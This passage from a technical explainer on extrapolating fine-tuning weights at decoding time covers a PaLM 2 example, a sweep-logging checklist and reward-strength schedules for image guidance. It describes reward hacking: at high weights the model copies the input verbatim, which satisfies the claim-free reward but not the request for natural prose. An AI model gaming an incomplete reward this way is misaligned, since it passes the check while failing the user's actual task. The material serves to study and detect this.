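Liu and colleagues also tried DeRa on the task of turning a list of arguments into natural prose without adding claims. They trained one PaLM 2 model on 723 human-labelled rewrites to recognise invented claims, then used it as the reward model for a second PaLM 2 model. The RL stage used only 60 training prompts, with β = 0.1.

The published example gives the model two arguments about student loans and bankruptcy to present. At w = 0.011, close to the base model, the response added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in either argument. At w = 2, it presented both arguments in ordinary prose and added nothing. At w = 5, it copied both arguments word for word, with stray numbers and characters between them. One example is not enough to estimate how often each problem occurs.

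The copying suggests that the reward is incomplete. A verbatim copy contains no invented claims, so it satisfies the reward but not the request for natural prose. A model retrained at β = 0.02 might also copy. The stray characters look more like magnified errors, and a plausibility filter would probably remove many of them. It would not stop the copying, because copied words are usually plausible. A better remedy for copying is a lower w or a reward that also measures how natural the prose is.

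### A checklist for extrapolation

For each weight in a sweep, log:

- The training reward, at least one independent quality score, and the share of outputs that beat the fine-tuned model's.
- The KL divergence from the base model, both per token and per response.
- The average response length and the share of responses that reach the length limit.
- How often the mixture draws tokens that the fine-tuned model considers very unlikely.
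- For DeRa, the estimated slope of quality and the spread of the weights W.
- For images, brightness, saturation and the variety among images for the same prompt, plus a second run with twice as many sampling steps.

Read some of the outputs as well. Verbatim copying, for instance, could easily go unnoticed in average scores.

If an independent score falls by more than its sampling noise, that is a reason to lower w, even if the training reward is still rising. Another reason is that many more responses reach the length limit. If unlikely tokens become more common, it is better to add the filter first and then repeat the sweep, because the best weight may change. If the training reward falls with no sign of junk tokens, the approximation is probably the cause, and a correction or a smaller step may help.

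Retraining makes sense when quality is still improving well above w = 1, since the original training was probably too short or too restrained. If quality falls while the training reward rises, it makes sense to improve the reward first. Wolf and colleagues found in their experiments that the most effective way to combine preference data was to train each reward model on everything collected so far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that more steps per round gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence when training was repeated in rounds with reference resets.

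Varying w within a response or image is promising but not well tested. For images, the best evidence comes from guidance with an explicit reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace a constant reward strength λ with

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\sigma_t^2},$$

where σ_t² is the remaining variance of the finished image, given the noisy one. If the variance starts at 1 and λ = 1, the strength is 1/3 in pure noise and rises to 1 at the end. In their Gaussian tests, a smaller constant strength could not reproduce the target. On a mixture of two Gaussians, the schedule corrected the loss of variety better than averaging over eight samples, with an eighth of the computation. They also report less reward hacking on the image generator FLUX.1. But RLG largely avoids the estimation error that this schedule corrects, so these results may not carry over. Jin and colleagues used a constant w throughout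 and left weights that vary over denoising steps to future work.

For text, the evidence for varying w is limited to the two small gains described earlier, from lowering InRa's weight on the second turn and from resampling selected tokens at w = 1.1. A constant w is therefore a sensible default, and any schedule should have to beat the best constant weight on prompts not used to choose either.
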